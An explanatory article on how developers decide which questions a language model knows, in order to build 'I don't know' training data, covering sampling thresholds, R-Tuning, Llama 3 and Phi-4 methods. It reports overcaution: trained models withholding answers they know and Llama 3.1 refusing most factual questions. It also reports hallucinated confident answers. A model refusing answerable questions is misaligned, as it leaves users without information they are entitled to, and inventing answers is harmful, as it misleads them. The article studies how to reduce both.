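# Determining what a language model knows in order to label honesty training data

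## Why "I don't know" labels have to be made for each model

A large language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its training determines which tokens are likely. It keeps writing even when it lacks the relevant fact, and the result is often a fluent false answer, which researchers call a hallucination. One remedy is abstention, where the model declines to answer with a reply such as "I don't know". Developers teach abstention with training examples that pair some questions with answers and others with an abstention. To write those examples, they first have to decide which questions the model knows the answer to. They record each decision as a known/unknown label, which applies to one question and one model.

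The right training target for a question can differ between models because they have stored different facts. For example, a developer might further train two models on the question "What was the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo?" The newer model's original training text has plenty about *Solo*, the 2018 film, while the older model's stops in 2015. If the target is "Solo", the newer model learns to recall a title it has stored, but the older model learns to guess, because it has no title stored. If the target is "I don't know", the older model learns to abstain where it has no answer, as the developer wants, but the newer model learns to withhold an answer it has.

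### Schulman's argument

The Han Solo question comes from a talk that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2023. The technology news site The Decoder reported the talk as "RL and Truthfulness – Towards TruthGPT", but research papers such as *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) cite it as "Reinforcement learning from human feedback: Progress and challenges".

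In Schulman's picture, a model holds something like a graph of facts, and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) teaches it a function that operates on the graph. If the answer is in the graph, the model learns to output it. If it isn't, the model learns to make answers up, even though the target is correct. The people who write the targets usually can't tell which case they are in. In The Decoder's account, which differs a little from the version above, incorrect answers teach a model to withhold information. The version with abstentions appears in the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg's write-up of the talk, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), where he points out that a model that copies another model's replies may learn to abstain on questions it could have answered.

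The argument depends on how a model responds to a training example whose answer it doesn't know, and Goldberg describes two possibilities. The model can memorise that one question and its answer, which does no harm and little good. Or it can generalise, and learn to answer new questions even when it doesn't know the answers. Developers fine-tune models hoping they will generalise, so the harm comes from the training working as intended.

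A forum post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, explains in terms of probability why imitation leads to guessing. Let *h* be something the writer of the example knew and the model does not, here the film's title, and let *x* be the reply. A model that imitates the writer well produces replies with probability

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h).

Drawing a reply from this sum is the same as drawing a value of *h* from the model's own prior and then replying as if the model had observed it. So the older model picks a plausible title and states it in the tone of someone who has seen the poster. When the writer knows less than the model, the model makes the opposite error and discards information to match the writer.

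Readers pushed back in the comments under Goldberg's note. One objection was that fine-tuning ordinarily changes all of a model's weights, so the Han Solo example may simply add the fact to what the model knows. Another reader pointed to OpenAI's own InstructGPT paper, in which models trained on demonstrations hallucinated less than models that had also gone through reinforcement learning. (A third replied that this was true only of the largest model.)

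Later experiments mostly support Schulman, though the first objection partly holds. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples more slowly than those that matched its existing knowledge, but it did eventually learn them, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it did.

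Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, ran a test closer to ordinary chat training, on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. They split each training reply into separate claims and questioned the model to find out which ones it could recall. From the same prompts they then built three training sets, in which the factual claims were all known to the model, half known, or all unknown. Each set contained the same number of refusals, 302. The researchers then asked for biographies of 500 people:

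| Known claims in the training replies | Claims with support in Wikipedia | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other training targets stayed within its knowledge refused often. It also made fewer supported claims in total, 2,679 against 4,268 for the model trained on the half-known set. The experiment used one small model and one dataset, and the number of claims per training reply differed slightly across the three sets.

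*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) offers a rival account of the mechanism, in which the damage is a kind of forgetting: training on unknown facts disturbs known ones. A result from Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, fits this account fairly well. They fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chat model from Meta, on the correct answers to 8,000 trivia questions, though the model very likely didn't know roughly a quarter of them. On a separate set of 1,000 questions that the original model had answered perfectly, accuracy fell to 87.7 percent. When they replaced the answers the model didn't know with abstentions, accuracy was 95.9 percent. A habit of guessing doesn't obviously explain why a model would start to miss questions it used to get right. The dispute matters less for someone preparing training data, because on either account the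 problem starts with targets that contain facts the model doesn't know.

### From a question dataset to a fine-tuned model

Goldberg concluded that supervised training on answers cannot avoid the problem, because nobody knows what the model knows. Most work on abstention data tries to find out instead. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, followed what has become the usual procedure, with Llama-2-7b-chat as the initial model (the model as it stands before abstention training):

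1. Take a dataset of factual questions that comes with an answer key. Theirs supplied nearly 79,000 questions for training.
2. Put each question to the initial model. They sampled ten answers per question and counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer.
3. Label the question. The share of sampled answers that are correct is the question's expected accuracy, and the question counts as known if that share reaches a chosen threshold. Cheng and colleagues required ten correct answers out of ten, whereas one of the methods that Yang and colleagues tested required only one.
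4. Write the targets. A known question gets a correct answer that the model itself produced. An unknown question gets a fixed abstention, in this case a sentence ending "I am not sure what the answer is".
5. Fine-tune the model on these pairs, then test it on fresh questions with labels made in the same way.

The same questions yield different training sets for different initial models. Larger Llama 2 models had fewer questions labelled unknown. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on labels from other companies' models, the results got worse.

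The dataset in step 1 is very often TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions with short answers. Its designers included documents to test reading comprehension, but labellers remove them so that the model has to answer from memory. Natural Questions consists of real queries that people typed into Google. Cheng and colleagues used it only to test whether abstention carries over to questions unlike the training data, and 75 percent of its questions came out as unknown for their model, compared with 55 percent for TriviaQA. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions with four options on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Grading only requires comparing letters, but a model that doesn't know the answer will still be right about a quarter of the time by guessing.

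Step 5 comes in two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to reproduce the target. For a question x and a target of N tokens y₁ … y_N, training lowers the loss

−(1/N) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which means that it raises the probability of each target token given the question and the tokens before it. The loss contains no term for whether the model had any basis for the answer, so that information can enter only through the choice of target.

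Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same question, one chosen and one rejected. A common method, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, and measures both against a fixed copy of the model so that the trained model doesn't drift too far from it. For a known question, Cheng and colleagues chose a correct answer and rejected "I don't know". For an unknown question, they chose "I don't know" and rejected one of the model's wrong answers. A mistaken label therefore gives the model a bad target and can also push it away from the reply it should have given.

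### Why builders test answers

For most models, nobody outside the developer can check whether a fact was in the training text. Yang and colleagues gave this as one reason for judging knowledge by a model's answers instead. The situation has not changed much for many widely used models. For example, anyone can download Qwen 3 Instruct, but Becker and colleagues note that its data mixture is unavailable.

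Open training data would not be enough to show what a model knows either, because a model doesn't memorise everything in its training text and cannot always use what it has memorised. Yang and colleagues observe that rewording a question can sometimes turn a right answer into a wrong one. Much stronger models also fail to use some facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues found that the strongest models they tested had encoded over 95 percent of the facts in their benchmark. The remaining failures were mostly failures of recall, and they clustered on rare facts and on reversed questions, as when a model can name the director of a film but not the film when given the director.

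So a "known" label means that the model can answer the question when someone asks it in this way. A fact that the model has stored but can't retrieve is labeled "unknown", and the model learns to abstain on it. That is sensible if users will ask the question in the same form, but less so if a little reasoning before the answer would have recovered the fact. According to Calderon and colleagues, reasoning can do this.

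### What an answer key measures

An answer key measures a model's truthfulness rather than its honesty, though researchers usually classify this work as honesty research. Yang and colleagues call a model honest if it states what it believes and truthful if what it states is correct. They imagine a model whose training text taught it that Abraham Lincoln was the first president of the United States. When that model answers "Lincoln", it is honest but untruthful. The answer key has "Washington", so the pipeline labels the question unknown and trains the model to say it doesn't know, even though it holds this belief as firmly as any other. The training makes the model less misleading to users but, strictly speaking, less honest.

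An answer key measures truthfulness. To use one to assess honesty, Yang and colleagues assume that a wrong answer to a general trivia question is more likely to be made up than sincerely believed, and that current models don't give wrong answers when they know the right ones unless something prompts or trains them to. The first assumption is reasonable for TriviaQA. Yang and colleagues do not extend it to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, where a model may well have learned the misconception. A correct answer can also be a guess. The older model in the opening example could easily guess "Solo" from the character's surname without knowing anything about the film.

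### The possible outcomes and the truthful rate

After training, each reply to a test question is correct, wrong or an abstention, and the question carries a label from the initial model. That makes six outcomes:

| Reply | Question labelled known | Question labelled unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model recalls the answer | A lucky guess, or a label that was too strict |
| Wrong | An error on a question the initial model could answer | A hallucination of the kind abstention training is meant to prevent |
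| Abstained | A withheld answer | A justified abstention |

Cheng and colleagues condense the table into a single number, the truthful rate:

truthful rate = (correct answers + justified abstentions) / all questions.

Correct answers count towards the truthful rate whatever the question's label. On TriviaQA, Llama-2-7b-chat reached a truthful rate of 66.9 percent when the researchers only instructed it to say "I don't know" if it didn't know. Supervised fine-tuning on the labelled data raised the rate to 74.8 percent, and direct preference optimisation raised it to 77.9 percent. A model that abstained on every question would have scored 55 percent, so the rate should be reported with its components.

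For the supervised model, those parts were 28.6 percent correct answers, 46.2 percent justified abstentions, 19.2 percent withheld answers and 6.0 percent wrong answers. Only 45 percent of the test questions were known in the first place, so the model withheld its answer on more than two in five of the known questions. The same figures imply that at least 2.8 percent of all the questions were labelled unknown but answered correctly. This is expected with a threshold of ten out of ten, because a question the initial model got right nine times in ten was labelled unknown in the training data.

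## Grading the model's own answers, once or many times

The quickest way to find out whether a model knows something is to ask it once and grade the answer. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), short for refusal-aware instruction tuning, bases its training method on that single answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) examines R-Tuning as one of two refusal methods chosen because they are widely adopted.

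### R-Tuning

Zhang and colleagues had the initial model answer every training question once. They put a question in a "certain" set if the model's answer matched the reference answer, and in an "uncertain" set otherwise. They could not fully control what a pretrained model writes, so for open questions they accepted any output whose first few tokens contained the reference answer. For multiple-choice questions, they counted the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer.

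In the main version of the method, both sets keep the correct answer as the training target. The answer is followed by a fixed question, "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", and then "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain set. If the initial model says "New York" when asked where Blaine Willenborg was born, the target is "Miami", followed by the fixed question and "I am unsure". The training loss covers the answer and the statement of certainty, but not the question.

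At test time, the model answers first. The researchers then append the fixed question and the words "I am", and the model completes the sentence. They combine the probability of the answer with the probability of "sure" into one confidence score.

This design is hard to reconcile with Schulman's argument. The model doesn't know the answer "Miami", so training still has it practise producing answers it cannot recall, and it only learns to mark them "unsure" afterwards. Zhang and colleagues kept the correct answers because they didn't want to discard useful training labels, and because a model that always gives both an answer and a confidence is easier to evaluate. The resulting model answers every question and marks some answers "unsure". It abstains only if a developer hides those answers.

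### R-Tuning against ordinary fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, ParaRel and MMLU, with three pretrained models: OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B (the numbers are billions of parameters). ParaRel contains short factual questions such as "Which country is Georgi Parvanov a citizen of?", and after removing duplicates they had about 25,000 of them in 31 domains. They trained on 5,575 questions from the first 15 domains and tested on 5,584 others from the same domains, plus 13,974 from the other 16. They divided MMLU in the same way, with 2,448 training questions. They compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning on all the questions with their correct answers.

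Their measure was average precision. Sort a model's answers from most to least confident. Let P(k) be the share of the top k answers that are correct, and R(k) the share of all the correct answers that appear in the top k. Then

AP = Σₖ (R(k+1) − R(k)) · P(k).

The score is high when the correct answers come first. If a model's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are correct, its score is about equal to its accuracy.

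| Test questions | Method | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar domains | R-Tuning | 93.23 | 93.64 | 94.44 |
| | Ordinary | 92.89 | 93.32 | 94.00 |
| ParaRel, unseen domains | R-Tuning | 69.41 | 74.61 | 77.30 |
| | Ordinary | 68.42 | 78.08 | 64.12 |
| MMLU, familiar subjects | R-Tuning | 24.96 | 59.05 | 68.87 |
| | Ordinary | 24.19 | 58.16 | 51.93 |
| MMLU, unseen subjects | R-Tuning | 24.75 | 68.69 | 77.41 |
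| | Ordinary | 26.08 | 66.38 | 67.38 |

R-Tuning scored higher in ten of the twelve comparisons, but many of the gains are small. On familiar ParaRel domains, the margin is always under half a point. On unseen ParaRel domains, LLaMA-7B did clearly worse with R-Tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning, 74.61 against 78.08. The three large gains are all with LLaMA-13B, and two of them are large in good part because the baseline scored lower with the larger model. On unseen ParaRel domains, ordinary fine-tuning fell from 78.08 with the 7B model to 64.12 with the 13B model. Zhang and colleagues take the widening gap as a sign that R-Tuning scales well. The gap could also come from a bad baseline run, which the table can't rule out because it gives no measure of spread.

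OpenLLaMA-3B's scores on MMLU are near 25, the level of guessing. Before any fine-tuning, the model got 21 percent of the test questions in the familiar subjects right, so the answers labeled "certain" were probably mostly lucky guesses.

The researchers also trained on five datasets at once and tested on those five and one more. R-Tuning had the higher average at every model size, which they offer as evidence that refusal is a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. But it lost six of the eighteen comparisons on individual datasets, and with LLaMA-7B it lost nearly ten points on MMLU. Its largest gains came on HotpotQA, where the prompt included documents containing the answer, so a "certain" label there means that the model can find an answer in a passage rather than recall one. On the dataset absent from training, R-Tuning gained between about one point and just under five.

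### Replacing the answer

Most later work resembles the variant that replaces the correct answer to uncertain questions with an abstention. Zhang and colleagues drew the abstentions from a list of sixteen stock phrases. Some of these, such as "There is much debate" and "It is impossible to know", claim more than that the model doesn't know the answer. When asked where Hippolyte Le Bas died, the resulting model replied that this was impossible to know, although he is known to have died in Paris.

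Replacement gives the familiar trade between accuracy and coverage. For LLaMA-7B on ParaRel:

| | Familiar domains | Unseen domains |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered after replacement training | 44.1% | 28.1% |
| Accuracy on those questions | 86.0% | 69.5% |
| Correct answers as a share of all questions | 37.9% | 19.5% |
| The same share for the initial model | 37.8% | 34.4% |
| The same share after ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% | 43.4% |

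The trained model chose roughly the right questions to answer. The initial model had been right on 72 percent of the familiar-domain questions that the trained model answered, against 38 percent overall. It follows that the trained model answered about 84 percent of the questions the initial model had got right. In the unseen domains, it answered only 51 percent of such questions.

The last row of the table matters most for labelling. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers in familiar domains from 38 to 64 percent on questions that were not in the training set, so the model can't have learned most of the facts it needed from the training examples. More likely it learned the kind and form of answer ParaRel expects and which answers are common. Some of the improvement is therefore better guessing, and some is knowledge that the initial model had but didn't express in a form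 the grader accepted. The figures don't separate the two. Either way, grading a single attempt by the pretrained model put many questions into the "uncertain" set that the same model could answer correctly after fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues also tried letting the choice of target change during training. After a first round with the replacement targets, they computed the loss for both the correct answer and the abstention and trained on whichever was smaller. On unseen ParaRel domains, LLaMA-7B then answered 49 percent of questions instead of 28 percent, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 70 to 56 percent. It gave more correct answers in total, but also two and a half times as many wrong ones.

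The labels seem to capture how difficult questions are in general, as well as the gaps in one model's knowledge. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, each question in both sets five times and measured how much its answers varied. For most datasets, its answers varied more on the questions that the LLaMA models had got wrong. Crude labels may work as well as they do partly because obscure facts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

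### What one try misses

If the initial model would answer a question correctly half the time, a label based on one sampled answer depends on chance. In a dataset with a thousand such questions, about five hundred would get an answer as their target and five hundred an abstention, even though the model's knowledge would be the same for both groups. *CalibraRL* (2026) likewise notes that a single incorrect response does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the knowledge.

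A model asked the same question repeatedly will often answer it correctly some times and incorrectly others. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports drawing 32 answers per question from three small models, with two to three billion parameters, and getting both right and wrong answers to many of the questions.

A developer can remove the randomness with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so the same question always gets the same answer. But the label still doesn't show how much more probable that answer was than the alternatives. If a correct one-token answer has a probability of 0.51 and a wrong one 0.49, the fact gets a "known" label, though a slight rewording of the question could make the wrong answer more probable. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of knowledge that models hold but don't express, uses a correct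 greedy answer as a sign that the model likely knows the fact, and describes this as a relaxation. To get wrong answers to the same questions, it then samples at a high temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, until an error appears.

### Expected accuracy and its sampling error

The usual repair is to ask m times and count. Write p for the probability that a sampled answer to a question is correct, and let cᵢ be 1 if the i-th sampled answer is correct and 0 if not. The expected accuracy that labellers record is an estimate of p:

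p̂ = (1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ.

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the standard error of its accuracy estimated from m samples is √(p(1 − p)/m). For p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.5 with one sample, 0.16 with ten and 0.09 with 32. So ten samples are enough to distinguish a question the model nearly always gets right from one it nearly always gets wrong, but not to reliably distinguish p = 0.5 from p = 0.6.

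The label depends on the rule that turns the count into a decision. If a question needs at least k correct answers out of m, its chance of getting a "known" label is

P(known) = Σⱼ₌ₖᵐ C(m, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʲ,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the m answers are correct. At the two extremes the sum is short. If all ten answers must be right, the chance is p¹⁰. If one right answer is enough, it is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

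| True accuracy p | One try | At least 1 right out of 10 | All 10 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 65% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 97% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 100% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 100% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 100% | 90% |

The ten-out-of-ten rule that Cheng and colleagues used labels a question "known" only 35 percent of the time if the model gets it right nine times in ten. A rule that accepts a single success, like the one Yang and colleagues tested, labels a question "known" 65 percent of the time even if the model gets it wrong nine times in ten. In both cases, applying the extreme rule to ten samples is less likely to give the natural label than grading a single sample.

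The two extreme rules act as soft thresholds on p. With 10 samples, a question has an even chance of being labeled "known" at p ≈ 0.93 if all answers must be correct, and at p ≈ 0.07 if only one must be. These thresholds shift as m changes. With 32 samples, the question at 0.9 passes the all-correct rule only 3 percent of the time, and the question at 0.1 passes the one-success rule 97 percent of the time. So a developer who raises m under either rule just to get a more precise label also changes what "known" means.

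A threshold in the middle makes better use of the samples. If at least five right answers out of ten earn a "known" label, a question the model answers correctly 70 percent of the time gets that label 95 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for one try. Wherever the threshold is set, the labels for questions close to it are still almost random. Choosing the threshold is a separate decision, and it has its own consequences.

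Sampling error affects the test set too, because researchers usually label test questions in the same way. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time, and the procedure labels the question known only if all ten sampled answers are correct. Two runs of the procedure will then give different labels 45 percent of the time. A trained model will therefore sometimes appear to withhold answers it knows, or to answer questions it doesn't know, only because the labels vary by chance.

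The binomial formula assumes that the ten answers are independent draws from the same prompt, and it accounts only for random variation between samples. If the wording of the question leads the model to answer wrongly, or the grader rejects a correct answer because of its format, the same problem can affect all ten answers, and increasing m won't fix it.

### Temperature, prompts and cost

Temperature changes p itself. Sampling at temperature T makes the probability of each possible next token proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T. A T below 1 favours tokens that were already likely, and as T approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

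Sampling settings can change how often a model answers correctly without changing what it knows. For example, if a question has two possible one-token answers, the model might give the right one with probability 0.9 at temperature 1 and the wrong one with probability 0.1. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises the right answer's probability to about 0.96, and the chance of getting ten right out of ten rises from 35 to 65 percent. If the right answer is instead the unlikely one, its probability falls from 0.1 to about 0.04, and the chance of at least one right answer in ten falls from 65 to 35 percent. Nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a set total probability, can eliminate an unlikely answer. The 32-answer experiment in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* used a temperature of 0.7 and a nucleus of 0.9.

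It makes sense to label at the temperature users will get, since the label is supposed to predict how the model will answer them. There isn't a single correct temperature for measuring knowledge.

Example prompts matter mostly for pretrained models that have had no chat training, because these models continue text and may follow a question with more questions. *GRAIT* (2025), which presents a method for weighting abstention examples, queries models on TriviaQA with a prompt that opens with three solved questions, each with the instruction to answer as simply as possible. The examples lead the model to give a short answer, which also makes grading by string match more reliable. Examples like these should recover some of the answers that LLaMA-7B apparently missed because of ParaRel's format.

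How much the choice of prompt matters depends on the model. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers varied the option labels, answer order and task prompt on MMLU. They found that the pretrained models' scores were very stable, especially for the largest model, with 405 billion parameters. Stable scores don't guarantee stable labels, though. If a new prompt switches fifty questions from right to wrong and fifty others from wrong to right, a hundred labels change but the score is the same.

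*REIN* (2026) presents a reinforcement learning method that places a question inside the model's knowledge boundary if at least one sampled answer is correct. The paper is more explicit than most that this boundary depends on the current model, the number of samples and the decoding settings. It does not treat the boundary as proof that a fact is present in or absent from the model's parameters.

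The number of answers to generate and grade grows in proportion to m. R-Tuning needed 5,575 answers to label its ParaRel training set. Cheng and colleagues used nearly 79,000 training questions, and ten answers to each would come to almost 790,000. The answers are short and take fairly little compute to generate, but a grader that is itself a language model adds another call for each one. Under the extreme rules, a developer can avoid most of this work by stopping at the first wrong answer if all ten must be right, or at the first right answer if one is enough. For a question at p = 0.5, either rule needs two samples on average. However, stopping early means the developer won't have the full count of right answers, which they would need to try a different threshold later.

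*KARL* (2026), another paper on reinforcement learning, objects to the whole approach because each new model needs its own extensive round of questioning and the labels don't transfer. This matters more for a company that releases several model sizes and retrains them often than for a laboratory with one model. *KARL* also describes R-Tuning as based on repeated sampling, which is true only of a variant that works without an answer key.

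### The factuality step in Llama 3

Meta's version of the procedure dispenses with a ready-made question dataset. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* states the principle that training after the pretraining stage should teach the model to "know what it knows" and should not add knowledge. The report describes the data generation in six steps:

1. Take a snippet of text from the pretraining data.
2. Prompt Llama 3 to write a factual question about the snippet.
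3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, with the original snippet as the reference.
5. Have Llama 3 judge how informative each answer is.
6. Where the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal.

Every question concerns something that was in the training text, so a wrong answer means that the model either didn't retain the information or can't retrieve it. The reference answer comes from the same text. In Yang and colleagues' Lincoln example, the judge would mark "Lincoln" right because the snippet agrees with it. The pipeline therefore measures something closer to what the model has absorbed, and is worse at catching errors absorbed from the text. Meta acknowledges that pretraining data is not always correct or consistent, and added a limited set of labelled data on sensitive topics where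 false or contradictory statements are common.

When a model grades its own answers, it can read the snippet, which it couldn't see when it answered. Comparing an answer with a passage is much easier than recalling the fact. The model may still make grading mistakes, by accepting a wrong answer that resembles the text or rejecting a right one that the snippet doesn't mention. The question writer can also produce questions that make no sense without the snippet.

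The informativeness score presumably separates confident invention from vagueness. An answer such as "he was born in Europe" may be true but useless, whereas refusals are meant to replace specific claims that are repeatedly wrong. The word "consistently" puts this pipeline near the lenient end of the table above. If it means every sample must be wrong, one lucky correct answer would prevent a refusal. Meta doesn't give the number of samples, the cut-off or any result for this step alone.

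Llama 3.1 models also abstain often in outside tests. In *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for hallucination, the 8-billion-parameter chat model refused 83 percent of factual questions, while OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 4 percent. The 405-billion-parameter version was wrong on 27 percent of the questions it answered, compared with 45 percent for GPT-4o, but it refused 57 percent of the questions it was supposed to answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026) allows a simpler comparison because Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B gave acceptable descriptions of the same share of its subjects, 38.8 percent. Llama hallucinated on 30.0 percent and Gemma on 58.7 percent, so they abstained on about 31 and 3 percent, respectively.

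These results are consistent with a model trained on many refusals. They don't show that the six-step pipeline is the cause, since the models differ in many other ways. The gap between 83 and 31 percent for nominally the same model also shows how much abstention depends on the questions.

Few developers could copy the first step exactly, because they would need the pretraining data. Those who have it could also consult it when a user asks a question. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a system that searches an index of the pretraining data for each question, replies "I don't know" if it finds no relevant document, and otherwise answers with the document in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues had mentioned that comparing against pretraining data would test knowledge more rigorously than their own method, but put it off because of the computation required.

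### Other developers' versions

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) says that, without any correction, phi-4 almost never admitted ignorance and would invent a plausible reply even when asked for the 297th highest-ranked tennis player. To correct this, Microsoft's researchers took trivia questions from sources such as TriviaQA and ran phi-4 several times on each to estimate its chance of answering correctly. GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer, a refusal, an unanswerable variant of the question and a refusal for that variant. An unanswerable variant might replace Amelia Earhart with an invented Edgar Greenwood in a question about crossing the Atlantic. These variants need no knowledge test, because no model can know the answer.

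For supervised fine-tuning, a question's target was the correct answer if phi-4 was usually right and a refusal if it was usually wrong. For the preference data, the researchers added a pair that preferred the correct answer to a refusal if phi-4 was sometimes right, and a pair that preferred a refusal to the wrong answer if it was sometimes wrong. A question with mixed results got both pairs, which together rank a correct answer above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer. The preference data therefore doesn't need a cutoff at p = 0.5. However, the pairs don't specify how often the model should attempt such a question, and one encourages it to answer while the other encourages it to refuse.

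The grading prompt instructs the judge to compare a submission with the answer key and not to solve the question, even if the judge disagrees with the key. The judge may return "True", "False" or "Uncertain". Relying on the key makes the labels more repeatable, but every error in the key carries over to them.

*Gemma* (2024), Google's report on its first-generation Gemma models, gives much less detail. It reports that examples of hedging and refusal improved factuality scores without hurting other measures, but does not explain how Google chose the questions for those examples.

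*DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) also applies the single-grade approach, but to a system that looks up material before it answers. The team entered the system in a contest that gave a point for a correct answer and took one away for a wrong answer. They labelled a query unanswerable if the current system had trouble answering it correctly. Such a label applies to the whole system, so better search results could make a question answerable without any change to the language model, and the team would then have to label it again.

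A single grade is too coarse for longer replies, because a biography can get the person's birthplace right and their career wrong. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* splits a pretrained model's response into separate factual statements or reasoning steps and checks each against reference information. The model can then be trained to keep the parts it got right and abstain on the rest.

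## Choosing how often the model must be right

Cheng et al. and Yang et al. both sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question from a Llama 2 chat model at temperature 1. Cheng et al. counted a question as known only if all ten answers were correct, while Yang et al., in a method called Absolute, required just one. If a model gets a question right four times in ten, Cheng et al. train it to abstain on that question and Yang et al. train it to answer.

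Cheng's group required ten correct answers out of ten "for the sake of simplicity". Yang's group wanted to encourage an answer wherever the model could succeed at least once in ten attempts. Neither group based its threshold on how serious a mistake would be.

### The break-even rule

Choosing a threshold amounts to putting a price on wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's answer is right with probability p, answering earns on average

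p − (1 − p)L.

This is more than the 0 points for abstaining when p(1 + L) > L, so answering pays when

p > L / (1 + L).

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one (L = 1), the break-even point is 1/2, and the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. The break-even point rises to 9/10 when L = 9 and falls to 1/10 when L = 1/9.

The ten-out-of-ten rule rejects questions that the model got right nine times out of ten, which makes sense only if a wrong answer does at least nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The one-in-ten rule accepts questions that the model got wrong nine times out of ten, which makes sense only if a wrong answer does at most a ninth as much harm as a correct one does good. The two studies' implied ratios of harm to benefit therefore differ by a factor of at least 81. A question has an even chance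 of being labeled "known" when the model's probability of answering correctly is about 0.93 under the first rule and 0.07 under the second, and these probabilities imply ratios of roughly 14 and 1/14. The high ratio might suit questions about drug doses, and the low one a brainstorming tool whose user checks everything.

The value of p should be the accuracy of the answers users will get. Both groups labelled with samples at temperature 1 but mostly tested with greedy decoding, which can have a different accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and three different wrong answers with probability 0.2 each. Its sampled accuracy is 0.4, but greedy decoding gives the right answer every time. If the model instead gives a single wrong answer with probability 0.6, its sampled accuracy is still 0.4, but greedy decoding is wrong every time. The break-even rule therefore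 doesn't directly give a threshold on sampled accuracy unless the model also samples its answers in use.

### Stating the threshold in the question

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the same formula in the other direction. They propose stating a confidence target t in a test's instructions and asking the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. The instructions also give the penalty for a mistake, t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 (the paper has 2, apparently a slip) and 9 for t = 0.9. Ordinary grading corresponds to t = 0, where a wrong answer loses no points, so never abstaining gives a model its best expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mainly use right-or-wrong grading.

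Earlier researchers had scored models with penalties for errors, but mostly without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues object that a hidden penalty makes it hard for developers to agree on a threshold, and that no model can be best at every hidden penalty unless it is always correct. They concede that the penalty should ideally reflect the real harm of a mistake, but that harm depends on the application and the users. If the instructions state the threshold, one model could be the best at every threshold. It would have to answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold, which they call behavioural calibration. A tester can check for this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

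Their proposal is about tests, but it points to a weakness of abstention data with fixed labels. Whoever makes the labels chooses one value of t, and the trained model applies it to every user.

### What ten out of ten produced

Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels from the ten-out-of-ten rule in several ways. For direct preference optimisation, they first fine-tuned the model on half of the data, then sampled its replies to the other half to build the pairs. They also used such pairs to train a reward model, which scores replies. In the best-of-ten method, the language model writes ten replies and the reward model picks one. In proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the language model trains to earn high scores from the reward model. The table shows percentages of all test questions, with a row added for a model that always abstains:

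| Method | Correct answers, TriviaQA | Justified abstentions, TriviaQA | Truthful rate, TriviaQA | Truthful rate, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 | 61.47 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 | 69.92 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 | 66.51 |
| Best of ten | 38.37 | 40.59 | 78.96 | 67.95 |
| Proximal policy optimisation | 35.90 | 40.57 | 76.47 | 65.21 |
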